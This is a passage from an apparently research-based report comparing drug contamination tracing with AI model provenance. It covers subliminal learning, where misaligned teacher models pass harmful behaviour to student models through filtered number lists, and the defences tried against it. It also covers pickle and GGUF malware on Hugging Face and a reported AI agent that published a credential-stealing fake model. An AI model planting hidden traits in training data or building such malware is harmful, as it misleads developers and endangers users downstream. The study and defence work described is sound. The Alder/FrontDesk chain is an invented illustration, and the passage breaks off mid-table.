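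Even so, no doctor could have noticed the effect. About one in three Americans gets cancer at some point, so about 2,700 of the 8,000 patients would get it anyway, and the tablets might add one case. Contaminated heparin, by contrast, made people ill within half an hour.

A study of patients would also have trouble detecting the effect. *Risk assessment of N‐nitrosamines in food* describes a study by Pottegård and colleagues that followed 5,150 Danish valsartan users for a median of 4.6 years, during which 302 developed cancer. The cancer rate was 9% higher with contaminated products, but the uncertainty ranged from 15% lower to 41% higher, so the difference could easily be chance. This makes a large short-term danger unlikely, but it can't test EMA's estimate of about one extra case over the lifetimes of a group that size, even if everyone in it had taken the most contaminated tablets for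 six years.

Stopping treatment was more dangerous than the NDMA, because untreated high blood pressure causes strokes and heart attacks. The FDA told patients to keep taking recalled tablets until they had a replacement. When losartan was at risk of running short in March 2019, the agency temporarily let some companies sell it with up to 9.82 ppm of NMBA, ten times the normal limit.

### Assessing the process as well as the product

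In 2019 EMA advised sartan makers to redesign their processes so that nitrosamines would not form. For instance, they could use a different solvent or destroy the azide after separating it from the product. They could also build the nitrogen ring earlier, so that later purification would remove more of the by-products.

In September 2019 European regulators extended the review to all medicines with chemically made ingredients, and later to biological medicines. EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) sets out three steps. The company first assesses whether nitrosamines could form at any stage of manufacturing its product. If they could, it tests for them, and if it finds any, it changes the process or otherwise reduces the amount.

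The company uses the assessment to decide which test to run, and the results can show that the assessment was wrong. Huahai investigated and concluded that only one of its processes could produce NDMA, but the FDA then found NDMA in batches from a process that did not use the suspect solvent. Several other makers assured the EMA that they had no problem because they used no sodium nitrite, but only a few sent enough test results to support this.

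A developer could assess an AI model similarly, by asking what each stage of training might introduce. For example, the hobbyist who merged Alder-Clinic with a friendlier model might have made it more likely to agree with patients who misremember their dose. Somebody who knew about the merge could test for that. Even with full records, such an assessment would be less reliable than a chemist's, because nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from its training data as well as a chemist can predict a reaction.

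In November 2020 EMA also changed where companies should test sartans, moving the limits from the active ingredient to the finished tablet. Nitrosamines can form after the ingredient leaves the factory. The heartburn drug ranitidine, for example, produces NDMA as it ages. Companies may still test at an earlier stage if they can show that no later step adds a risk.

The deadlines for medicines already on the market passed in 2023, but as of July 2025, anyone applying to sell a new medicine in the EU still had to submit a risk evaluation, and companies had to revisit old evaluations whenever new information appeared. By then, EMA had published limits for more than 170 nitrosamines. It considers its response a success because few medicines became unavailable. EMA is judging its own work here, though since 2023 it has also run a sampling programme that checks companies' assessments against laboratory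 results.

Nitrosamines that form from the active ingredient itself are now the harder cases, because a manufacturer can replace a solvent but can't remove the part of the drug that reacts or purify a finished tablet. EMA cites an estimate that about 40% of marketed products may be at risk of forming them. Regulators plan to add nitrosamines to the international guideline on DNA-damaging impurities in May 2028, ten years after the customer's complaint to Huahai.

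## Traits passed on through training data: subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model trained on text written by a teacher model can acquire one of the teacher's traits, even when the text has nothing to do with the trait and filters have removed every visible sign of it. They called this subliminal learning, and Nature published the work in April 2026. Inheriting a trait this way can resemble the contamination of valsartan with NDMA, which nobody added on purpose and which the purity tests in use could not find.

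### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues started with a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family and gave one copy, the teacher, a system prompt about a favourite animal. The owl version begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time" (quoted in van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*). Cloud and colleagues then asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and filtered out every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without ever giving it the owl prompt. Finally, they asked the student to name its favourite animal.

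As a control, a second student had the same training on lists from a teacher without a favourite animal, to test whether fine-tuning on numbers alone changes a model's answers about animals. According to the journal's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026), the student whose teacher had a favourite animal or tree named that favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control student.

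The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through math problems step by step, according to *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, Brodsky's article for IBM, which draws on an interview with Cloud.

A taste for owls is harmless, so Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, models that give harmful or deceptive answers. The student still produced harmful answers after they removed numbers with negative associations from the lists. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on two open models in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful answers 0% of the time before training and 29.5% after training on number lists from a malicious copy of itself. Llama 3.1 8B barely changed, going from 0% to 0.6%.

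The researchers in these tests deliberately made the teacher misaligned, but this can also happen by accident. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can make it misaligned on many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Suppose a firm fine-tunes Alder to write insecure code for testing a security scanner, and the model also begins to give dangerous medical advice. If the firm later uses Alder to write training data on a harmless subject, a second developer's model trained on that data could inherit the misalignment, though neither firm intended it.

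### What a shared starting point guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teacher and student models that start from the same weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates it briefly.

Write Δ_T for the teacher's change, a list of how far training moved each of its weights from the common starting point. Write J for a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For small changes, the teacher's outputs have then moved by JΔ_T. The student sees this gap between its own outputs and the teacher's, and takes one small training step to reduce it. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much it would help to close the gap, which gives the student's change:

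Δ_S = η JᵀJΔ_T,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. To compare the two changes, multiply them weight by weight and add up the results. This sum is their inner product. It is positive if the changes point in broadly the same direction and negative if they oppose each other. Here it is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

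The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The student's first step therefore never goes against the teacher's change, and it has a component in the same direction unless the teacher's change didn't affect the outputs the student is trained on.

Suppose a model has two weights, and its output is the first weight plus twice the second. Training raises the teacher's first weight by 0.3 and lowers its second by 0.1, so its output rises by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The student trains only on that rise. With η = 0.1, its first weight rises by 0.01 and its second by 0.02. The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the inner product of the two models' weight changes is still positive, at 0.3 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001.

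This calculation doesn't depend on what the outputs are about. If the teacher took a small training step towards preferring owls, a student that copies its numbers takes a step that, to a first approximation, can't reduce its own preference for owls. The guarantee disappears if the two models start with different weights, because the gap between their outputs then reflects every other difference between them, and the inner product can have either sign.

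The proof covers only one small training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens after the first step, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

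On 78% of training steps, the student's update pointed slightly towards better digit reading. The alignment was very weak, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but it added up over roughly 300 steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the spare outputs just as well as before. This is good evidence that the weak alignment caused the transfer, at least in a network this small. The method has limited use as a defence because they needed labelled digits to work out which component to remove, and a developer who doesn't suspect a trait has no equivalent data for it.

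Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse the same kind of network and find that more spare outputs pass more of the skill to the student. Zhang and Chen add that once the teacher's weights are far from the common starting point, the approximation behind the proof no longer holds and the student learns less.

### Which students are exposed

If subliminal learning depends on a shared starting point, the same data should affect some students and not others. Brodsky reports that number lists from GPT-4.1 nano passed on a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but had no effect on Qwen 2.5. Brodsky describes the condition as a shared architecture, but two models can have the same architecture and different starting weights. Cloud is more precise in the interview, saying that teacher and student must be "derived from the same base model".

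Liu and colleagues tested this with three models, each of which acted as a teacher and wrote 40,000 number lists. For each pairing of teacher and student, they picked the 10,000 lists expected to affect that student most, which gave the trait a good chance of passing to the student. The first figure in each cell is how often the student named owls, and the second is how often a student of a malicious teacher gave harmful answers.

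| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% / 45.2% | 1.0% / 0.4% | 2.1% / 0.2% |
| Llama | 1.0% / 0.4% | 6.8% / 0.8% | 1.5% / 0.4% |
| Gemma | 2.1% / 0.0% | 0.8% / 0.8% | 29.3% / 8.2% |

Untrained Qwen and Llama name owls about 1% of the time, so most of the mixed pairings show little or no transfer. The earlier experiment, in which DeepSeek's censorship did not transfer to a student based on an OpenAI model, fits this pattern, though the failure may have had other causes.

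Ancestry therefore helps predict which models are at risk. A student that a competitor trains on FrontDesk's answers is more likely to inherit a hidden trait if it began as Alder than if it began as an unrelated model, because FrontDesk also descends from Alder. Comparing weights can identify the student's base model, and so show an investigator which possible teachers are most concerning, but it can't identify the actual teacher. Many developers are exposed this way without knowing it. More than 170,000 models on the Hub are derived from Qwen, so a developer who fine-tunes Qwen on downloaded text may well be using the output of another Qwen descendant.

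It is less clear how close the relationship has to be. Each teacher in these experiments was a base model with a special prompt or one round of fine-tuning, whereas FrontDesk is several tiers from Alder.

### How a list of numbers carries a preference

Liu and colleagues explain the transfer as a gradual drift. For each list, they compare how probable it is when the model has the owl prompt with how probable it is under neutral prompts:

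gap = log P(list | owl prompt) − average log P(list | neutral prompt).

A positive gap means that the owl prompt makes the list more likely. Individual lists can have gaps of either sign, but the average over the lists that the owl-loving teacher writes can't be negative. Suppose the prompt raises the chance that the next number is 285 from 1.0% to 1.1% and lowers the chance of 574 from 1.0% to 0.9%. The gaps are about +0.095 and −0.105. The negative gap is larger in size, but the teacher writes 285 more often, so the combined contribution of these two numbers to the average is still slightly positive (0.011 × 0.095 is more than 0.009 × 0.105).

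Training makes the student more likely to write such lists. One way this can happen is that its weights shift as though the owl prompt were always present, which also changes its answers about animals. At the start of training, a single list's gap only weakly predicted its effect on the student, with a correlation between 0.05 and 0.27. When Liu and colleagues sorted the lists into ten groups and trained a student on each for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's drift was 0.77 to 0.85. Some of the increase comes from averaging, which removes noise, but the ordering of the groups was clear.

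Blank, Bhatia and colleagues had reached a similar explanation in June in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They found that the owl prompt acts mostly like one fixed adjustment to the network's internal activity, and that the student learns nearly the same adjustment. When they cancelled it while the teacher was writing number lists, the lists passed on almost none of the preference for owls. Directly adding the corresponding adjustment for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not make the model prefer that animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences from number lists either.

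If the signal is spread thinly across thousands of lists, a filter has nothing obvious to remove. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the lists of a teacher model that preferred pandas from those of a control, and its AUROC was 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing. A more powerful classifier might do better. Filters do no better on ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher that preferred a particular animal paraphrased existing text, and strict checks confirmed that the paraphrases kept the meaning. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was on unrelated subjects, and by 18.1 when the text contradicted the preference.

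A developer can instead intervene during training. Liu and colleagues penalised the student whenever it drifted too far along the direction of a known trait, which cut harmful answers in Qwen from 29.5% to 6.4% with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. This works only for traits the developer knows to measure. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, a method that finds and blocks a trait without the developer having to specify it. The researchers tested it on one Qwen model, and it assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently in every task, which would not be true of a planted backdoor.

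### Where the results disagree

Van der Weijden and colleagues could not repeat the main experiment with GPT-4.1 models because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for them. They instead tested three open models and found a strong effect in Qwen 2.5 7B, a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B. In Qwen, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, while the student of a teacher that loved Trump did so in 78%. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The researchers do not know why Ministral was almost unaffected, and they suggest that finding out might show other developers how to avoid the problem.

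Results for Llama conflict. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, whereas Liu and colleagues report that Llama students named owls 17.8% of the time on average when their teacher preferred owls. The standard deviation was 22.5 percentage points, so some runs must have shown a strong effect and others hardly any. The other four animals that Liu and colleagues tested all stayed below 1%.

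The effect also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. Most of these experiments trained only an adapter, and Nief and colleagues found that the adapter's size made a difference. In Qwen, transfer was strongest with a small adapter for cats and with a larger one for eagles, owls and wolves, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full training. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer with full training in Pythia-160M, a research model with 160 million weights. With a much higher learning rate, they also got transfer from the simplest training algorithm, which Blank and colleagues had thought could not produce it. Some of the negative results may therefore reflect the settings chosen, though a model 40 times smaller than Qwen 2.5 7B may also behave differently.

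Nief and colleagues found that an inherited trait can depend on the system prompt, which complicates product testing. They fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher that loved wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal under the same prompt, the student said wolf up to 50% of the time. Without a system prompt, the rate never rose above about 13%, compared with 9% for the untrained model. The researchers reasonably conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but a tester who uses the wrong prompt could also miss a trait that customers would see. The company that sells FrontDesk might hide an inherited trait by writing its own instructions, and bring it back by editing them.

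### Transfer between unrelated models

Tang and colleagues challenge the rule that teacher and student must share a base model. They trained thousands of students on number lists and counted how many showed a stronger preference for the teacher's favorite animal than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
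| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in design | 14% | 2.5 points |

This many students would very rarely score above every control by chance, so the transfer between unrelated models is real. It is usually small, although the largest gain between Pythia models with different starting weights was 61 points. The strongest cases in Pythia often came after unusually long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. These findings are consistent with the mathematical result, which gives a guarantee only for related models and does not rule out transfer between unrelated ones.

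A labelling error nearly undermined the experiment. Tang and colleagues discovered that some published Pythia models described as having different starting weights did not, so they had to train two new models themselves. Descriptions of a model's ancestry can therefore be wrong even when its developers publish nearly everything.

Transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities instead of its chosen words, as laboratories often do when they train a small model from a large one. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher had a stronger effect than one made from the student's own base. This transfer is partly ordinary leakage, because a teacher that prefers bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability even in text about something else, and the student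 trains on those probabilities. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the comparison, transfer dropped sharply, and from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model it almost disappeared.

They also cite two earlier groups, Draganov and colleagues and Aden-Ali and colleagues, who passed preferences between model families through filtered prose. Prose can carry more meaning than numbers, so it is harder to be sure a filter has removed every hint of a preference.

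Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes an experiment closer to commercial practice. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts taken from another model's training data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student inherited two of its habits: doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in an artificial test. The student inherited neither habit when the answers came from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

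In 734 of the prompts, an answer mentioned a date. Deleting these prompts had almost no effect on the date confusion, but keeping them and replacing their answers with the Chinese models' answers removed it. The remaining Gemini answers probably contained milder versions of the same habit, which shaped the model's behavior when no other training data covered dates.

Google DeepMind counts this as evidence against subliminal learning because the two Gemini models started from different weights. Tang and colleagues' results weaken that argument, since different starting weights reduce transfer but don't prevent it. The more ordinary explanation still seems more likely to me than a hidden signal, because the blackmail appeared to follow from Gemini's readiness to role-play, which is visible in its answers.

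The cause makes little difference for tracing, because in both cases the teacher's identity predicted the trait and filtering the text did not remove it.

If a model has learned from several teachers, a developer can also look for the source of a trait by replacing one teacher's answers, retraining the model and checking whether the trait goes away. This requires a record of which teacher wrote each example, and each test requires another training run.

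### What a record would have to name

Neither weight comparison nor the Hub's form reveals a student's teacher, so tracing this half of a model's ancestry currently depends on what developers choose to record. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* suggests that tracking provenance and testing the model that generated the data may still work where filters fail. Asking a teacher for its favourite animal is easier than searching 10,000 lists of numbers for signs that it prefers owls.

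An auditor would need more than the teacher's name to trace an inherited trait. In the main experiments, the teacher and student started with identical weights, and the trait came entirely from the teacher's system prompt. An auditor who tested the teacher without that prompt would find an ordinary model. A useful record would give the exact version of each model that generated training data, the instructions it had at the time, and which examples it wrote. It would also have to cover datasets the developer got from others, which may combine the output of several models.

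The comparison with valsartan does not extend to testing. Once chemists knew about NDMA, any competent laboratory could measure it in a tablet, regardless of who would take it. The effect of a list of numbers, however, depends on the model that learns from it. Lists from the same malicious Qwen teacher led a Qwen student to give harmful answers 45% of the time and a Llama student 0.4%. A certificate that a dataset is clean would therefore mean little unless it named the base models used to test it.

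## A flagged model and its descendants: tracing forward when nobody can order a recall

The FDA could trace Huahai's valsartan forward because drug companies had to tell it who made their active ingredients. No authority keeps this kind of information for AI models, but Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tried to follow unsafe models through public records. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models, roughly 0.7% of those on the site, that a scanner from the security firm Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Then they searched for the code, applications and derived models that used them.

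### Files that can run code

Nguyen and colleagues examined the use of 289 flagged models more closely, and 237 had the same type of flaw in the file that holds the weights. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, has traditionally saved weights in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data that the computer carries out in order when somebody loads the file.

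Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains how loading a pickle file can run an attacker's code. One kind of instruction in the file imports a Python function, and another runs it with whatever input the file supplies. The function can be `exec`, which runs text as a program. In the site's demonstration, loading a file prints a taunt before returning the expected friendly message. An attacker could use the same method to copy passwords. The program would run before the model answered any questions, and the weights could be sound, so neither a benchmark nor a weight comparison would reveal it.

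The safer alternative to pickle is safetensors, a format that stores the weights with a table of their names, shapes and positions, and contains no instructions to run. Hugging Face notes that the security firm Trail of Bits has audited it. To convert a model, somebody loads the pickle file once, preferably on an isolated computer, and saves the weights as safetensors. The conversion removes any code in the file but leaves the weights unchanged, so a backdoor in them would survive.

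PyTorch also has a restricted loader that refuses dangerous instructions. According to *SafePickle* (2026), it blocks 15% of the files on Hugging Face, many of them legitimate, and developers who need a blocked file have to switch the protection off. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a copy of Microsoft's speech models, includes 25 voice files that users can load only with the protection off.

### One sentiment model and its users

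Apart from test files, the flagged model with the most references in code was a small one that classifies sentences as positive, negative or neutral. Nguyen and colleagues shorten its full name, `lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student`, to distilbert-student. According to lxyuan's *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, the maker distilled it from a larger model in May 2023, in 33 minutes of training. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file can run code.

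Nguyen and colleagues found 594 references to the model in 449 GitHub code repositories. Five of these also publish container images, packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run. One belongs to activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks. The file that Nguyen and colleagues cite there is written in TypeScript, which can't normally load a pickle file, so activepieces probably sends text to a copy of the model on somebody else's server. If so, the server's owner is exposed to the flaw, but the people who install activepieces are not.

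The model also appears in 82 Spaces, which are applications that Hugging Face hosts for its users. Some of them load the model directly, so harmful code in the pickle file could run on Hugging Face's computers.

Finally, developers had fine-tuned distilbert-student into 24 child models, which had 11,925 downloads in total. Only four of the children had moved to safetensors. Protect AI had not scanned most of the others, and several set off warnings about the functions their pickle files import.

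These child models may have inherited only the file format. When a developer fine-tunes a model, PyTorch loads the parent's file, keeps the weights in memory and later writes them to a new file, normally without the parent's other instructions. But those instructions have already run on the developer's computer by then, and they could have altered the weights or the programs that save them. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) warns of indirect attacks like this, which the firm calls Sleepy Pickle.

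There is no report that distilbert-student ever harmed anyone. Nguyen and colleagues write in one place that the scanner identified such models as "confirmed malicious artifacts", but elsewhere only that the flaw "could potentially be exploited". They report 655,000 downloads for the model. An older copy of its page shows 1,887,647 in one month, so their figure is probably monthly too. With that many users, a program that stole passwords would probably have drawn complaints.

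The same page shows that the repository also held a safetensors version. Most of these projects would load the model with the Transformers library, which normally picks the safetensors file when both are present. Many of the 449 repositories may therefore never load the flagged file.

Other copies lie outside the routes that Nguyen and colleagues searched. Clarifai offers the model on its own platform as *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments*. Spark NLP's *distilbert_base_multilingual_cased_sentiments_student_pr_1_pipeline* (2025) has an almost identical name but credits the training to a different person, Lyubka. It is probably a copy or a fine-tune of lxyuan's model, though only the name connects them.

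### Thousands of projects, few recorded children

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search for all 16,977 flagged models.

| Route | Flagged models found there | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Derived models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 children, 43 of them also flagged |
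| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

Four models account for 206 of the 419 children, and one of them, the image-recognition model YOLO11, has 100. The 24 children of distilbert-student account for 52% of all the children's downloads. Someone with little time could therefore cover a good part of the known spread by warning the users of a few models.

The number of children is the least reliable of these totals. Nguyen and colleagues found children through the `base_model` tag, so they missed every child whose uploader left the tag out. The tag is especially important for models like *distilbert-new2*, a child of lxyuan's model whose name would fit a fine-tune of any DistilBERT model. Its card describes the training data as "an unknown dataset" and has "More information needed" under intended uses and limitations. The card does name the parent, apparently because the training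 program filled in the tag automatically.

Wei and colleagues found usable parent links for 29% of models on the whole Hub. If the same share of the flagged models' children declared a parent, the true number of children would be about 1,400. This estimate is very rough because the Hub-wide count includes models with no parent and the flagged models may not be typical.

The figures for inherited flags also don't agree. Nguyen and colleagues report 57 when they look for flagged models' parents, but 43 when they look for their children. The two counts should match, because both cover flagged models with a flagged parent, and the difference isn't explained. Either number is small beside the 3,765 flagged models that declare a parent. Most uploaders therefore seem to have introduced the flaw themselves, perhaps just by saving the weights as a pickle file, unless the scanner missed it in the parents.

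The code search looked for each model's exact name, so it missed programs that assemble the name from parts, and it could not cover private code. It also counted harmless references. The model with the most references, 976 in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated software tests.

The list of flagged models is also incomplete. Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository, and the scanners did not detect it. ReversingLabs, another security firm, found two malicious models on the Hub that had not been flagged.

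To find out how many references lead to a real risk, Nguyen and colleagues studied the code that loads the models. They found 554 places where a program loads a flagged model in a way that is relevant to its flaw, and 553 of these lacked a safeguard. The proportion probably overstates the danger, because they counted a program as unsafe if it didn't mention an optional safeguard. Transformers loads safetensors files by default when they are available, and PyTorch has used its restricted loader by default since version 2.6. The risk is clearer in 48 places where the developer had explicitly allowed code from a model's repository to run.

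None of the recurring patterns in this code included a check of the file's origin or integrity. Some programs loaded the model only under certain conditions, but these were practical, such as whether the computer already had a copy.

### Recipients and warnings

A recall requires a list of the people who received the product, somebody with a duty to notify them, the power to withdraw the product, and a check that the withdrawal worked.

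Hugging Face has only part of the list. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the site "counts downloads, not people", and anyone can download most public models without an account. An uploader can require users to log in and accept conditions first, which produces a list of accounts. That is more than Alder's laboratory has, but it does not show which products the account holders built or who copied the model from them.

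Hugging Face doesn't accept a duty to notify either. Its *Malware Scanning* states that the site scans every file whenever somebody changes a repository, and its *Third-party scanner* describes how Protect AI's results also appear on the site. The warning is a small tag beside the file. The site's documentation says "it is your responsibility as a user" to check whether something is safe. A developer who downloaded distilbert-student in 2023 has had little reason to visit the model's page again.

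Ordinary software has tools such as GitHub's Dependabot, which alerts a project when one of its components has a known vulnerability. Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent for models. They suggest building a warning into the functions that programs use to download from the Hub. This could reach many people with little effort, since many toolkits rely on the same few functions, but it would not reach a product that keeps its own copy of the weights and never downloads them again.

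### Taking a model down

Hugging Face can quickly withdraw a model from its own site. On 24 November 2026, the security firm JFrog found that an AI agent had published a fake Llama model containing a program to steal login details. The site disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories that day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim. The agent had put the malicious code in Python files beside the model, so avoiding pickle would not have protected a user who let the repository run its own code.

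Deleting a repository is easy to justify when it contains nothing but malware. Deleting a useful model that has an unsafe file could do more harm than good, because every program that fetches distilbert-student by name would stop working. Its owner could instead delete only the pickle file and leave the safetensors version, so that those programs would get only the safe file.

Hugging Face also advises developers to pin a model, which means always fetching the same version. Pinning protects them if somebody later adds malicious code, but it also keeps them from receiving fixes.

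Later changes to a model can be dangerous. On 26 November 2026 Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five with deliberately malicious files, which had 2,428 downloads. All five used GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers. An uploader called Mir2k had hidden a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer. It was stored after the last of the weights, in a part of the file that GGUF loading software never reads. Days later Mir2k changed the chat template, the small program that prepares a conversation for the model, so that the model would begin every answer with a command. If the user ran the command, it unpacked and started the hidden program. Somebody who had pinned the earlier version would have had the hidden program on disk but not the changed template.

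By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. That day KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that one of the files, by a second uploader, was still available on another site, Ollama, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick had compared the files' hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents and are practically never the same for two different files. A recall needs this kind of check, but here a news site did it on its own initiative. KIberblick also points out that people who had downloaded the models still have them.

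### Where the copies go

A model's maker has no more control over the copies than the hub does. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) records that the company released a program for generating long spoken conversations on 25 August 2025 and removed the code on 5 September after finding that people had misused it. AEmotion Studio reports that Microsoft also took down the weights of the largest version, VibeVoice-Large, that day, but the account aoi-ot had uploaded a copy the day before. AEmotion Studio duplicated that upload and restored the missing code from a version kept by volunteers.

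Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute it. The uploader of *VibeVoice 7B*, who took the weights from the Chinese site ModelScope, cites the licence and invites anyone who disagrees to file a copyright complaint. Microsoft withdrew the model because of how people used it. If it had found a backdoor in the weights, these copies would contain the backdoor too, and the licence would still allow people to share them.

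Users also re-upload banned models to other sites. After Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models that recreate real people's likenesses, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Even on a single site, removing one repository may leave close relatives online. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had stripped of safety refusals and advertised for "offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker (2026) found that the same account still offered another GLM-5.3 without refusals in November (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). The company did not explain why it had removed one and not others. Its policy bans models designed for attacks, so the advertising may have prompted the removal, but an investigator tracing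 a flaw in the weights would need both versions.

Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* goes further, describing a service meant to keep models available permanently. The service turns openly licensed models from Hugging Face into torrents, which users share directly with one another, so a model survives when a site removes it. Its operators present this as protection against censorship, and it does help researchers who need an old model to test, but it would also preserve a model with a dangerous flaw.

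Pirate Face also publishes each file's official hash from Hugging Face, so anyone who knew the hash of a flawed file could recognise an exact copy under any name. The method fails once someone changes the file. For instance, AEmotion Studio's software can quantise VibeVoice-Large to four bits when it loads the model on a small graphics card. If a user published the result, its hash would not match any file Microsoft had released, and an investigator would have to suspect the connection and compare the weights.

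## Drug tracing laws, model bills of materials and signatures: what records can prove

Nobody keeps a list of who received a flawed AI model and what they built from it. The United States has been building such a list for medicines since 2013, under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act. Software groups have designed records that could do something similar for models, and a few laws now make developers disclose part of a model's ancestry.

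### A law that follows the package

The Act covers prescription drugs in finished form, such as tablets and capsules. It traces them by the package, which the U.S. Code defines as the smallest container that a manufacturer intends for sale to a pharmacy. Each package has an identifier with a drug code, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date. When a package changes hands, the seller passes on the lot number, the date, and the names and addresses of both parties. The seller also states that it did not knowingly ship a suspect product or supply false information.

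A buyer can then check that the manufacturer assigned the identifier on a package. This helps against counterfeit and stolen medicine, but it would not have stopped Baxter's adulterated heparin, because those vials were genuine and their identifiers would have matched.

The Act would not have prevented any of the other contaminations either, even if they had all happened in the United States. It traces finished medicines, not ingredients such as solvent or crude heparin. The glycol, the fake heparin and the carcinogen in valsartan all entered with an ingredient or formed during its manufacture.

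The Act could have sped up the heparin and valsartan recalls, because lot numbers were often missing and some repackagers were hard to trace. Full package records would have shown which clinic or pharmacy bought which lot, and from whom, but not which patients received it, because the Act doesn't count filling a prescription as a transaction.

Congress had passed the Act before the valsartan recalls, but the stricter tracing was not required until November 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement*. RAPS's *FDA grants small dispensers two-year delay for DSCSA tracking rules* reports that the FDA then allowed companies a year to get their systems working. The FDA says it later gave manufacturers until May 2025, wholesalers until August and larger pharmacies until November.

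Small pharmacies, whose owners employ no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and technicians, are still exempt from some requirements. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* gives them until 27 November 2027. ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* notes that they must meanwhile follow the rest of the Act.

An AI law on this pattern would cover FrontDesk's path from its seller to the clinics that use it, but not Alder, the base model four steps earlier.

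### Writing down a model's parents

Software companies record a product's components in a bill of materials, a list in a format that programs can read. When somebody finds a security hole in a component, a company can search its lists to see which of its products are affected. A model bill of materials records weights and training data in the same way. Ajibode and colleagues note that the two main standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for a model's architecture, training data and upstream models.

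In CycloneDX, a component can have a `pedigree` entry that lists its `ancestors`, while SPDX 3.0 records relationships between separate items, so one model can be `descendantOf` another and `trainedOn` a dataset. The table shows the main fields filled in for three tiers of the invented chain: Alder, the fine-tune Alder-Clinic, and the hobbyist's merge of Alder-Clinic with Alder-Chat.

| Field | Alder | Alder-Clinic | The merge |
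|---|---|---|---|
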